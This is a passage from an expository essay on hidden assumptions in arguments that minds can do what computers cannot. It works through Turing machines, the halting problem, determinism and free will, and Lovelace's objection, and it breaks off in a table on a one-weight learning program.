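# Hidden assumptions in arguments that minds can do what computers cannot

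## What these arguments claim, and what a computer is

People argued about whether machines could think long before anyone built an electronic computer. Ada Lovelace, writing in 1842 about Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, denied that it could originate anything. Philosophers and mathematicians have since proposed other limits on machines. Many of these claims are predictions, which engineers can test by building better machines. An impossibility argument makes the stronger claim that no computer, however good, can do or have something that minds do or have. Famous examples are J. R. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem (1961), Hubert Dreyfus's case against machines that follow rules (1972) and John Searle's Chinese room (1980).

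Most of these arguments share a skeleton:

1. Minds do X.
2. No computer can do X.
3. So no computer can match a mind.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and X means the same thing in each. The problem is usually a hidden assumption, an unstated premise that the conclusion needs.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing listed some of the Xs that people had suggested to him. They said machines would never be kind, have a sense of humour, tell right from wrong, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience or do something really new. Turing noted that people usually offered no support for these claims. He guessed that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. He attributed many of these machines' limits to their small memories. But a survey of existing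 machines cannot support a premise about all possible ones. Turing himself asked whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well, and a single imaginable machine that does X would make premise 2 false.

### What X may be

Sometimes X is a behaviour, such as winning at chess or grading an essay. Engineers can test such a claim by trying to build the machine, and these claims have a poor record. Russell and Norvig, in *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter from an older edition of their AI textbook, cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared trained experts with simple statistical formulas at tasks like predicting which students would succeed on a course. The formulas predicted better in 19 of the 20 studies he looked at. In the same chapter, they write that computers did not yet excel at open-ended conversation, which was fair at the time. In 2000, according to the Internet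 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, the average judge at the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, could still pick out the machine every time. Anyone who had based an impossibility argument on that result would have to withdraw it now.

X may instead be an ability that covers unlimited cases, such as telling whether any given arithmetical statement is true or responding sensibly to any situation. No finite run of successes proves that a machine has such an ability, or that a person does, though critics of machines mention the point about people less often. Mathematics is useful in this debate because one proof can cover infinitely many cases.

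X may also be an inner state, such as understanding or feeling. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quotes, would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". No performance can show that a machine has such a state, since it might do everything we do and feel nothing. Philosophers therefore distinguish weak AI, the claim that machines could act intelligently, from strong AI, the claim that such machines would really be thinking.

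People who make these arguments switch between these meanings. Turing noticed that when he described a method by which a machine might do X, his critics were seldom impressed, because they thought any mechanical method was rather base. Critics who objected for that reason meant an inner state by X, even if they called it something else.

A related mistake is to conclude that computers cannot think at all. The claim that some artificial computation is thought is independent of the claim that all thought is computation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Showing that one human ability is not computation refutes only the second claim. Computers would then be unable to match us in that respect, but they might still think.

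### How strong the "cannot" is

"No computer can do X" may mean that no computer could do X, whatever its program and however much time and memory it had. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is beyond computation, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. He is probably right about the standard of proof, but it applies only to this strongest sense of "cannot", and he sets physical limits aside.

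A weaker claim is that no computer built by a given method can do X. Russell and Norvig read Dreyfus this way, saying that his criticisms apply to programs that reason by explicit logical rules. They joke that his *What Computers Can't Do* would have drawn less attention if it had been titled *What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do*. A result about one method can be true and useful, but it doesn't show that computers built by other methods can't do X.

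Another claim is that no one will ever build a computer that does X. Some problems are solvable in principle but practically impossible, because a machine would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. These limits come from physics and limited resources, and they may well apply to brains too, which are also finite.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

To judge a claim about every possible computer, we need a definition that covers machines nobody has built. Turing gave one in 1936. "Computer" was then a job title, held by thousands of clerks who did long calculations by rote, and Turing based his definition on an attempt to describe exactly what such a clerk can do.

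What the clerk follows is an algorithm, a finite procedure of exact steps that a person can carry out without judgement. Long multiplication is one. Logicians speak of an "effective method", for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions:

- it consists of a finite number of exact instructions;
- if nobody makes a mistake, it produces the result in a finite number of steps;
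- a human being could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil;
- it demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

A program is an algorithm written so that a machine can carry it out, except that a program does not have to finish, and many run forever.

A Turing machine is a minimal model of the clerk. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, with one symbol on each, and a head that scans one square at a time. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states. For each pair of state and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

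Running a Turing machine by hand makes it easier to understand. The following machine adds two whole numbers. It comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, with the states renamed. A block of 1s stands for each number, with one extra 1 so that zero has a mark too. Zero is 1, one is 11, and two is 111. A single 0 separates the two numbers.

- State A, scanning 1: write 0, move right, go to B.
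- State B, scanning 1: leave it, move right, stay in B. Scanning 0: write 1, move right, go to C.
- State C, scanning 1: leave it, move left, stay in C. Scanning 0: leave it, move right, go to D.
- State D, scanning 1: write 0, move right, halt.

To add one and one, start in state A on the leftmost 1. Bold marks the square under the head.

| After step | State | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| start | A | **1** 1 0 1 1 |
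| 1 | B | 0 **1** 0 1 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 1 **0** 1 1 |
| 3 | C | 0 1 1 **1** 1 |
| 4 | C | 0 1 **1** 1 1 |
| 5 | C | 0 **1** 1 1 1 |
| 6 | C | **0** 1 1 1 1 |
| 7 | D | 0 **1** 1 1 1 |
| 8 | halt | 0 0 **1** 1 1 |

Three 1s remain, which stand for two. The rules work by filling the gap between the blocks and then erasing the surplus 1s. The rules contain no reference to numbers; people interpret the 1s as numbers. The same few rules add any two numbers, so a finite table covers infinitely many inputs.

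This machine is deterministic, meaning that its present state and input fix its next state, but they do not fix what the input will be. Turing's toy example was a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever. A table gives the wheel's next position for either setting of the lever, but whoever operates the lever chooses its setting. Turing also described computers with a random element, whose instructions include throwing a die. Letting a Turing machine choose arbitrarily among several next moves does not allow it to compute any more functions.

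A rule table is a string of symbols, so it can be written on a tape. This makes possible a universal machine, which is a Turing machine that takes a description of any other Turing machine as input and does what that machine would do. It keeps the other machine's rules in one region of its tape and a running record of that machine's state and tape in another. It repeatedly finds the rule that matches the latest entry in the record and writes the next entry. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine except that its memory is finite. Speed and memory aside, all general-purpose digital computers can therefore produce the same outputs from the same inputs, given suitable programs.

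A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof that generate theorems. It is closely related to the Turing machine, since a Turing machine can print the theorems of a given system one after another without end. But a formal system takes no input, so nothing that happens outside it affects what it proves.

### The Church–Turing thesis

Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proposed a link between the clerk and the machine, now called the Church–Turing thesis. In Turing's version, whenever there is an effective method for obtaining the values of a mathematical function, some Turing machine can compute that function. In other words, a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure. Mathematicians call a function computable if a Turing machine can compute it.

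The converse is easy to show, because a person with enough paper can always work through a machine's table by hand, as above. The thesis can't be strictly proved, since one side of it is an informal idea, but the evidence for it is very good. Church's definitions looked nothing like Turing's, yet they pick out exactly the same functions, and nobody has found a procedure that a clerk could follow and a Turing machine could not. The thesis is about human calculation by rote, though people often mistake it for the claim that computers can do whatever brains do.

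### The halting problem

No Turing machine can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the standard example of something Turing machines cannot do, and its proof is short.

1. Suppose that someone has written it, and call it H. Given the text of any program and any input, H always stops and correctly prints either "halts" or "runs forever".
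2. With H in hand, it is easy to write a further program, D. Given the text of a program P, D uses H to find out what P does when P's input is its own text. If H prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now run D on the text of D. If D stops, then H printed "runs forever" about this very run, and H was wrong. If D never stops, then H printed "halts", and H was wrong again.
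4. So H gives a wrong answer about D whatever happens, which contradicts the supposition that it is always correct.

In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) studied a slightly different question, about machines that are meant to keep printing digits forever. He used it to show that the decision problem "can have no solution". The decision problem is to find a method for determining whether any given formula in a basic system of logic is provable.

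This is a proof about "no computer at all" in the strictest sense, and Rapaport treats it as the model of what an argument against machine intelligence would have to achieve. The proof rules out a single program that is right about every case, but it does not produce a particular case for which no computer could give the right answer. For any one program and input there are only two possible answers, so a trivial program that prints the right one exists, even if nobody knows which answer is right.

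The proof also doesn't show that people can do better. By the Church–Turing thesis, no clerk with a rulebook can decide every case either. People who use insight instead of a rulebook face hard cases too. For example, suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians failed to settle in well over two centuries of work. So if X is "decide every halting question", premise 2 of the skeleton is secure but premise 1 is doubtful.

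### Where the hidden assumption gets in

Arguers commonly prove a limit on something easier to analyze than a computer (a rulebook, a formal system, or a learner that has to cope with the worst possible data) and then conclude that all computers have the same limit. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the stand-in is as capable as any computer, which often goes unstated.

Yee (1993), in *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing*, wrote that critics had been attacking surrogates for Turing machines in two of the best-known arguments. Arguments from Gödel's theorem concern formal systems, which take no input and so cannot learn, while a Turing machine can take in information and change its behaviour. The Chinese room, on his reading, concerns only universal machines. "P is true of every computer" may therefore mean every Turing machine or only every universal one, and proving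 it for universal machines does not establish it for all Turing machines.

Yee's logic is right, but how much the ambiguity matters depends on X. A universal machine can reproduce the outputs of any Turing machine, so if X is a piece of behaviour, proving that no universal machine can produce it under any program also proves that no Turing machine can. If X is an inner state or a way of arriving at the output, the proof might not extend to all Turing machines, because a machine can reproduce another's outputs without arriving at them in the same way. Yee's point about formal systems applies more widely, since a machine that takes input can behave differently from one that takes none.

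Hidden assumptions also commonly enter on the human side of the comparison. Russell and Norvig observe that it is all too easy to show rigorously that a formal system cannot do X, then claim without evidence that humans can do X by some informal method of their own. Turing had given the same answer to the argument from mathematical logic. He said there are proofs that any particular machine has limits, but people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has none. These arguments tend to compare the machine with an idealised person who makes no mistakes and never runs out of time. We also judge human limits more leniently. No human could add up ten billion ten-digit numbers in a lifetime, but we do not conclude from this that humans cannot really think.

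### Putting "brain" for "computer"

One can expose many of these assumptions by replacing "computer" with "brain" in the argument, adjusting the details to fit, and checking whether the result rules out brains as well. For example, someone might argue that a computer cannot understand anything because it consists only of parts that obey physical laws, and none of those parts understands anything. A brain also consists of such parts, and no single neuron understands English. Russell and Norvig use this check against the intuition behind the Chinese room. They argue that one could just as well look at a collection of cells, "blindly operating according to the laws of biochemistry", and ask where the mind is.

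If an argument rules out brains, and brains do produce minds, then one of its premises is false or missing. That still does not show that computers can do X. A dualist, who holds that the mind is something over and above the brain, can accept the result and say that brains alone do not think either. Someone else may give up premise 1 and deny that people have X, as some philosophers do with free will. The most common reply is that brains cannot fairly be substituted for computers in the argument because the two differ in some way that matters. Searle, for example, holds that neurons have causal powers that a program by itself does not supply. He may be right, but his argument then depends on this difference, and he needs to give a reason to believe that it matters.

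Passing the check does not guarantee that an argument is sound, either. "Only living things can think, and no computer is alive" does not rule out brains, but it assumes the point in dispute. An argument can always avoid ruling out brains by citing a feature they lack, such as having a programmer or being made of silicon. The check cannot show whether that feature has anything to do with X.

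## Programmed behaviour and predetermined behaviour

One feature that computers have and brains apparently lack is a program, and many people think that a program leaves no room for free choice. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A computer's program fixes what the computer does.
2. Nothing fixes an intelligent or free act.
3. So no computer acts intelligently or freely.

Premise 1 sounds like plain fact. Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, told BBC radio listeners in May 1951 that a computer carries out its programmer's instructions "literally and blindly", as Jones reports in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (2004). Ari Schulman gives a similar but more careful description in an essay for The New Atlantis. In his example, an office worker alphabetises the boss's books by finding the book that comes first in the alphabet, swapping it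 with whatever stands first on the shelf, and repeating this with the books that remain. Anyone who follows this procedure on the same jumbled shelf goes through the same steps and ends up with the same order. Schulman adds that even so-called randomized algorithms are deterministic in practice. He is mainly criticising people who casually describe the mind as software, but a reader who accepts his description will probably find premise 1 obvious.

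The picture is mostly accurate, but people use "fixed" both for the claim that the same input always gives the same output and for the much stronger claim that the output is always the same.

### Four things "fixed" can mean

Someone who says that a program fixes a computer's behaviour might mean any of these:

- The program text alone settles the behaviour, whatever input and experience follow. This is what "predetermined" means here.
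- The text settles the behaviour together with all the input and everything that has happened to the machine so far. A deterministic machine is fixed in this sense.
- Somebody could foresee the behaviour without running the program or working through its steps by hand.
- The behaviour is inevitable, and would happen whatever else happened.

Small programs show how much programmed behaviour differs from predetermined behaviour. Lister prints the numbers from one to ten and stops. Thermostat reads a temperature and prints "on" if it is below 18 degrees and "off" otherwise.

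Guesser is a program that learns to predict whether a person will press L or R next. It counts how often each key has followed the other or itself and, before each press, prints the key that has most often followed the last one pressed. Suppose Ann has pressed L, R, L, R, L, and Ben, using another copy, has pressed L five times. Ann's copy prints R, because R has followed L twice and L has never followed L. Ben's copy prints L, because L has followed L four times. The two copies have the same program text and have just received the same key press, but they print opposite guesses.

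Clicker is attached to a Geiger counter that sits next to a weak radioactive source. Clicker counts the clicks for one second and prints "stay" if the number is even and "go" if it is odd.

| Program | Does the text alone fix it? | Do text, input and history fix it? | Can anyone foresee it without doing the steps? | Would it happen whatever else happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lister | yes | yes | yes | yes, unless someone pulls the plug |
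| Thermostat | no | yes | yes, for a known temperature | no |
| Guesser | no | yes | for simple patterns of key presses | no |
| Clicker | no | only if the clicks count as input | no, only the odds | no |

Only Lister is predetermined. It is also the program that most resembles people's idea of a computer.

Clicker's entry for text, input and history is hard to settle because it depends on whether the clicks count as input. If they do, then text and input determine what Clicker prints, and the uncertainty lies in the radioactive source. But almost any computer is deterministic if "input" includes everything that might vary. Premise 1 is then safe, but we learn very little about the computer from it.

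When Guesser learns, its counts change but its counting procedure stays the same. A program that changes with experience may seem to break its own rules, a paradox Turing discussed in 1950. He wrote that the complete rules of a learning machine never change, because they already cover how the machine will react to any history. The rules that do change are lesser ones with only "an ephemeral validity", and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

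The argument looks weaker once we separate these senses, at least for intelligence. Premise 1 is true of ordinary computers if "fixed" means fixed by text, input and history. Premise 2 is plausible if "fixed" means predetermined, because a creature that did the same thing regardless of its situation would be stupid. But there is nothing stupid about responding in the same way to the same situation. A doctor who gave different diagnoses to two patients with identical symptoms, histories and test results would not show more intelligence than a consistent one. If we read "fixed" the same way throughout, one of the premises is false or at least unsupported, although freedom is a harder case.

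### Determined but hard to foresee

People often assume that if a computer's behaviour is predetermined, someone must be able to predict it. Max Newman, a Manchester mathematician who spoke three days after Hartree, said that a computer obeys its instructions only in the sense that a train obeys the points, going to Crewe or to Macclesfield depending on how they are set. Jones thinks the comparison could mislead, since anyone can know a train's route beforehand. Newman added that it is not difficult to write a moderately long program whose course even its author cannot predict.

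A very short rule can produce very different sequences from neighbouring numbers. One such rule is to halve a whole number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, and to repeat this until the result is 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps and never goes above 40. From 28, it takes 18 steps and never goes above 52. From 27, it takes 111 steps. That sequence begins 82, 41, 124, 62, 31, then climbs with many dips to 9,232 at step 77 before reaching 1.

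The rule and the starting number determine every one of those values, and each is easy to check. Yet nothing about 27 suggests that it will behave so differently from its neighbours, and no known formula gives the number of steps for every starting number without in effect going through them. Whether every starting number leads to 1 is the Collatz problem, which went unsolved for more than eighty years after Lothar Collatz thought about such sequences in the 1930s. Failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. For programs in general, though, the halting problem has been proved unsolvable, which means that no single method can tell, for every program, even whether it will stop.

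Turing described a program that, unlike the tripling rule, is hard to predict only for someone who doesn't know its instructions. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these results to predict the program's output for an untried number. Anyone with the program text could have predicted it by working through the instructions.

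Turing was answering people who thought that no laws govern human behaviour because nobody has found any. If observers could study a tiny deterministic machine for a thousand years without finding its laws, as he thought they could, then our failure to predict people is poor evidence that their behaviour is undetermined. His challenge didn't prove this, and he didn't publish the program. Cryptographers now routinely write programs like it. Because proofs of security are hard to find, they mostly trust the ones in everyday use on the grounds that clever people have tried for years to break them and failed.

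Computers are in one respect more predictable than most of nature. The French mathematician Laplace imagined an intellect that could work out the whole future from the position and motion of every particle. Turing pointed out that tiny errors would ruin such a forecast, since moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Engineers design digital computers to keep small errors from growing in this way, so fairly accurate knowledge of a machine's state now gives fairly accurate knowledge of its state many steps later. If brains behave more like avalanches, they will be harder to predict than computers, but they could still be just as determined.

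Predictability may not matter much to freedom. List (2024) notes in *Can AI systems have free will?* that people are often quite predictable because they choose for intelligible reasons. An honest official who turns down every bribe is easy to predict, but few of us would call her less free than a colleague who might accept or refuse.

### Turing's radio talk

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, his talk in the BBC series on 15 May 1951, Turing argued that computers could in principle be programmed to behave like brains, but he raised free will as a difficulty for this view. Behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but the behaviour of a programmed computer is "completely determined". He suggested that the feeling of free will we all have may be an illusion, or that we may really be free although nothing in our behaviour reveals it. In the second case, even a machine that imitated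 us very well would be "a mere sham". He did not know how anyone could decide between the two possibilities.

On both of Turing's alternatives, a computer could still behave as we do. Free will is therefore at most an argument against strong AI, not against weak AI.

Turing left out a third answer, that an act can be both determined and free. Philosophers call this view compatibilism, and List cites a recent survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers accepted it. Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing was a compatibilist of an unusual kind. She starts from his remark that whether we call something intelligent depends partly on "our own state of mind and training", and in *Turing and Free Will* she extends the idea to freedom. She calls the result response-dependence compatibilism in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (2020). Part of her evidence is a line from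 the broadcast, where Turing said that if a machine did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say it had originated something. But that line is about originality, and when he spoke directly about free will, he assumed that one of his two alternatives was "the correct one". Her reading is therefore less convincing as an account of what Turing believed, though it may be a good theory of freedom.

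### Adding chance

Turing said that, whichever alternative is correct, a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will. One could make its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added that this was not really necessary, because it is easy to design a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. In 1950 he had suggested basing the machine's choices on the digits of pi, which look random but can be calculated.

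Programmers call numbers of this kind pseudo-random, and most programs that need chance use them. Schulman is right about these programs, because they will make the same "random" choices again if they start from the same state. But he is wrong if he means that no computer can do otherwise. Clicker's next word depends on radioactive decay, and according to the standard view of quantum physics, nothing determines in advance when an atom will decay.

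A procedure can include random steps and still always produce the same result. Schulman describes a faster way to sort the boss's books, in which the worker picks a book at random, puts earlier titles to its left and later ones to its right, and then repeats this on each side. The random picks change the steps but not the final order of the books.

Some people in Turing's day said that a computer with a random element had free will. Turing reported this but added that he would not use the phrase himself. His reluctance makes sense because nothing fixes what Clicker will print, yet nobody would say that Clicker chooses to stay or go. If premise 2 were a complete account of free acts, adding a Geiger counter to a computer would be enough to give it free will.

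### Determinism and inevitability

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for decades that determinism does not threaten the kinds of freedom we care about. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), extracted on Book Excerptise, he uses Peter van Inwagen's definition of determinism, that at any instant there is "exactly one physically possible future". Dennett argues that this does not make the future inevitable, because "inevitable" means unavoidable, and a deterministic world can contain things that are good at avoiding harm.

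A chess program may look several moves ahead, find that its opponent is threatening checkmate, and move its king to safety. Its calculation is deterministic, but the program still avoids checkmate, and it would lose without the calculation. David McAllester, an AI professor quoted by Boylston Chess Club (2005), says such a program's move is determined "and yet it still has 'options'", in the sense that the rules allow several moves and the program has not finished evaluating them. He sees no difference between this and his own situation when he has not yet made up his mind.

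We can test whether an event depended on something by asking what would have happened without it. A commenter at the blog Crooked Timber (2010) gives the example that if he had not wanted coffee that morning, he would not have had any. This can be true even if determinism is true. Determinism does not imply fatalism, the view that things will happen whatever we do. Even Jerry Coyne, a biologist who thinks free will is an illusion, writes in *Misunderstandings about determinism* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) that determinism does not mean "unalterable". Kicking a dog changes how it behaves, even if earlier causes determined the kick.

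Dennett and Christopher Taylor also developed an account of what it means to say that someone could have done otherwise, using the example of two chess programs that play each other repeatedly on the same computer. The programs use pseudo-random numbers, so the games differ. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes Dennett and Taylor's observation that switching the computer off and restarting it would produce exactly the same series of games.

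Suppose that one of the programs loses a game in which it failed to castle, and we ask whether it could have castled. Taylor and Dennett distinguish a narrow and a broad reading of this question. On the narrow reading, we keep every detail of the computer's state as it was, so the program could not have castled. On the broad reading, we look at what the program does in similar positions with slightly different numbers. If it often castles in those games, then it was able to castle in this one. Another program, whose author forgot to include castling, never castles in any game. Only the broad reading distinguishes the two programs, because on the narrow reading neither could have castled.

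The philosopher J. L. Austin wrote that he had missed a short putt he could have holed, and that he meant in conditions "as they precisely were". He then said that further experiments might confirm this. But any further putt would take place in slightly different conditions. The experiments therefore make sense only if Austin was making a broad claim about his ability, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010) explains.

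Taylor and Dennett treat causes similarly. If determinism is true, the complete state of the universe just after the Big Bang was sufficient for Lee Harvey Oswald to kill John F. Kennedy, but it was not necessary, because many slightly different early universes would also have led to the killing. Someone who wants to know why Kennedy died or who was to blame learns nothing from a description of the early universe, but learns a good deal from hearing that Oswald pulled the trigger. In the same way, a programmer who wants to know why a chess program gave up its queen will look at how the program evaluated the position.

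List defends alternative possibilities in a different way. A complete description of a computer's circuits may leave only one possible next state, while a description of its goals and options leaves several. He argues that choices exist only at the level of goals and options, so only the possibilities at that level matter. Looking for a choice among logic gates would be as odd as looking for one among neurons. A critic will say that List gets an open future by leaving out details, and that any process has several possible outcomes if we describe it vaguely enough. List's best answer is that we need this level of description to explain what people do. That is a good reason to keep talking about choices, but it may not reassure someone who fears that the omitted details already determine the outcome.

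### The incompatibilist reply

Incompatibilists think no determined act is free. They can agree that chess programs have skills and avoid checkmates, and still object that Dennett is answering a different question. One reader of Philosophical Disquisitions complained that Dennett's approach was like saying the golfer could have made the shot if the grass had been at a different angle. A man who regrets a betrayal wants to know whether he could have done otherwise that evening, with the past exactly as it was, so it does not help him to hear that he usually behaves better on similar evenings.

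Van Inwagen made this worry into a formal argument, the Consequence Argument, in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). Let H be a complete description of the world at some time before there were any people, L the laws of nature, and A a true statement that someone did a certain thing. Let N(p) mean "p is true, and nobody has or ever had any choice about it". Van Inwagen assumes that nobody has a choice about a logical truth, and that if N(p) and N(if p then q) are both true, so is N(q).

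1. If determinism is true, H and L together logically imply A. So it is a logical truth that if H, then if L then A.
2. Nobody has a choice about logical truths, so N(if H, then if L then A).
3. N(H), because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
4. From 2 and 3, N(if L then A).
5. N(L), because nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
6. From 4 and 5, N(A). Nobody had any choice about the act.

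Thomas McKay and David Johnson (1996) found a flaw in the rule that takes us from N(p) and N(if p then q) to N(q). In their example, someone could have tossed a coin but did not. She had no choice about its not landing heads, because she could not have made it land heads, and the same is true of tails. Van Inwagen's rules then imply that she had no choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But she did have a choice about that, because she could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and repaired the argument by tightening the definition of having no choice.

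Most compatibilists who take the repaired argument seriously question what it means to have no choice about the past or the laws. David Lewis (1981) argued that he could have raised his hand even if determinism was true. If he had, he argued, some law of nature would have had to be slightly different, but it does not follow that he could have broken a law. Opponents find this hard to believe, and the question remains unsettled even though compatibilists are in the majority.

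If the Consequence Argument works, it rules out free choice for everything in a deterministic world, including brains as well as computers. To use it to distinguish people from computers, one must also assume that human choices are not determined.

Robert Kane did add this, and tried to say where the indeterminism occurs. He argued that we are ultimately responsible for an act only if we are responsible for whatever was sufficient to cause it. If everything had a sufficient cause, we would have to be responsible for things that happened before we were born. He concluded that some acts must lack a sufficient cause. In Kane's best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley and is torn between stopping to help and hurrying on. He supposes that this conflict stirs up her brain activity enough for undetermined events among her neurons to affect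 the outcome. Whichever she does, she does it for her own reasons and succeeds at something she was trying to do. Kane calls such choices self-forming actions, because they shape the character that later determines many of our other choices.

The usual objection is that this makes her choice a matter of luck. If an exact copy of her with the same past might have walked on, nothing about her explains the difference. Kane replies that luck does not always remove responsibility. An assassin whose arm might twitch at the wrong moment is still responsible if he hits his target. That is a decent reply to the view that chance always excuses, but it doesn't explain why chance should give her more control over her choice than she would have without it, which is the main weakness in his theory.

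### Where brains and computers might differ

Suppose first that human choices are determined, as Coyne believes. In *A philosopher tries to rescue free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2017), he compares our brains to chess-playing computers because both can produce only one output from given inputs. If he and van Inwagen are both right, neither brains nor computers have free will. If Dennett is right about freedom instead, being determined doesn't count against either brains or computers having it.

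If human choices are not determined, a computer's choices need not be either. Information Philosopher, which argues that real chance is important, criticizes Taylor and Dennett on the grounds that a chess computer connected to a source of quantum randomness would not replay the same games after a restart. That criticism may be fair, but it also means that a programmer could give a computer something like Kane's torn decision. Two processes would pursue conflicting goals, and the random decay of radium would affect which one won. Someone who denies that this computer chooses freely can't give determinism as the reason.

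They can say that the computer has no efforts or reasons of its own, but this is a claim about inner states and would apply with or without the radium. Or they can say, as Roderick Chisholm did, that a person can cause a choice directly, without any earlier event causing the person to do so. Chisholm's view would separate us from any machine whose behaviour consists entirely of one event leading to another, whether by law or by chance. But it is a claim about how human choices come about, and we cannot find out whether it is true by studying programs. Schulman similarly asks, towards the end of his essay, "Is nature itself procedural?", and suggests that the outcome of AI research may depend on the answer.

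A defender of the original argument could reply that programs matter because somebody writes them on purpose. We tend to excuse people whose desires someone else has planted. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom imagined neuroscientists who manipulate a man's brain so that he decides, by his own selfish reasoning, to commit a murder. He then changed the story step by step until the manipulators were gone and only ordinary determinism remained, and argued that no step restored the man's responsibility. If Pereboom is right, the absence of a programmer doesn't make a determined brain free. Someone who thinks the programmer does matter is probably worried less about whether the machine could have done otherwise than about whether its acts are really the programmer's.

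## Whether a machine can do only what its programmer put into it

The idea that a machine's achievements really belong to its programmer is older than any working computer. Ada Lovelace gave the best-known version in 1843, in the notes she added to her translation of an article about Babbage's Analytical Engine by Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers made her remark into an argument:

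1. A person wrote the machine's program.
2. Everything that comes out of the machine follows from its program.
3. So that person put in everything that comes out, and the machine originated nothing.

### What Lovelace was claiming

In *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace assessed the design of one particular machine, which nobody had built. She warned readers against "exaggerated ideas" of the Engine's powers, in a passage reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012). She wrote that the Engine could follow mathematical analysis but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths" (quoted in Libarynth's *the analytical engine*), and that its job was to help us use what we already know. She still expected it to influence science indirectly, because mathematicians who rearranged their subject to suit the Engine would see that subject in a new light.

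Lovelace thought the Engine could print results that nobody knew yet. In a letter to Babbage that summer, she wanted an example of something the Engine could work out before any person had, and she chose the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many branches of mathematics. She also suggested that the Engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could use. So by "originate" she must have meant more than producing something new, probably finding a truth or a method that nobody had told the machine how to look for.

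Turing later restated Lovelace's objection as the claim that a machine can "only do what we tell it to do". Lovelace herself wrote, without the "only", that the machine can do whatever we know how to order it to do. How much it can do therefore depends on what we know how to order, and that will include learning if people find out how to order a machine to learn.

Turing quotes Hartree's earlier comment that her remark does not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself", although no machine built or planned in her day seemed to have that property. Turing agreed, and added that the Engine might in a sense have had the property without her knowing. It was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any learning machine built later. He remarked that she and Babbage had no obligation to claim all they could have. Her remark was a fair report of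 what people then knew how to do with the Engine, and it becomes an impossibility argument only when someone adds the three steps above.

### From writing the rules to supplying the results

Premise 2 leaves out the input. Two copies of Guesser, the program that learns to predict key presses, had the same program text but made opposite predictions for Ann and Ben.

Even if a program takes no input, so that everything it prints follows from its text, the conclusion still needs the hidden assumption that whoever supplies some rules also supplies everything that follows from them. We don't believe this anywhere else. In the 1820s, geometers proved that nine notable points of any triangle lie on a single circle. The theorem follows, more or less, from postulates that Euclid wrote down over two thousand years earlier, but nobody says that Euclid put the theorem into them.

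The assumption is easy to miss because "put in" can mean that the programmer caused the output, knew what it would be or intended it. Someone who writes a program to print the numbers from one to ten does all three. But someone who writes a program that follows the Collatz rule (halve even numbers; triple odd numbers and add one) and starts it at 27 causes it to print 9,232, perhaps without knowing or intending that it will. People who make this argument show at most that the programmer caused the output, but they credit her as if she had thought of it.

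Turing blamed the confusion on a fallacy that he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to. They assume that as soon as a mind knows a fact, it knows all the fact's consequences. If that were true, working out consequences would be worthless, and a machine that did it would add nothing.

Turing made this diagnosis while answering a variant of the objection, which holds that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he had done his own calculations hurriedly and carelessly. He expected critics to reply that the surprise was a creative act on his part and no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book requires just as much of a creative act.

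That answer is fair, but surprise is still weak evidence of originality, since dice and blown fuses also surprise people. If a working program surprises its author, she did not know what it would print, so she did not put the result in by knowing it. But her surprise isn't enough to show that the machine deserves any credit for the result.

### A learner with one number

Learning programs make the gap between author and output easy to see, and the smallest example needs only one adjustable number, which programmers call a weight. The weight starts at 0. Whenever someone types in a target, the program moves the weight half-way towards it:

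new weight = (old weight + target) / 2

| Targets typed so far | Weight if every target is 2 | Weight if every target is −2 | Weight if the targets go 2, −2, 2, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| two | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| three | 1.75 | −1.75 | 0.75 |
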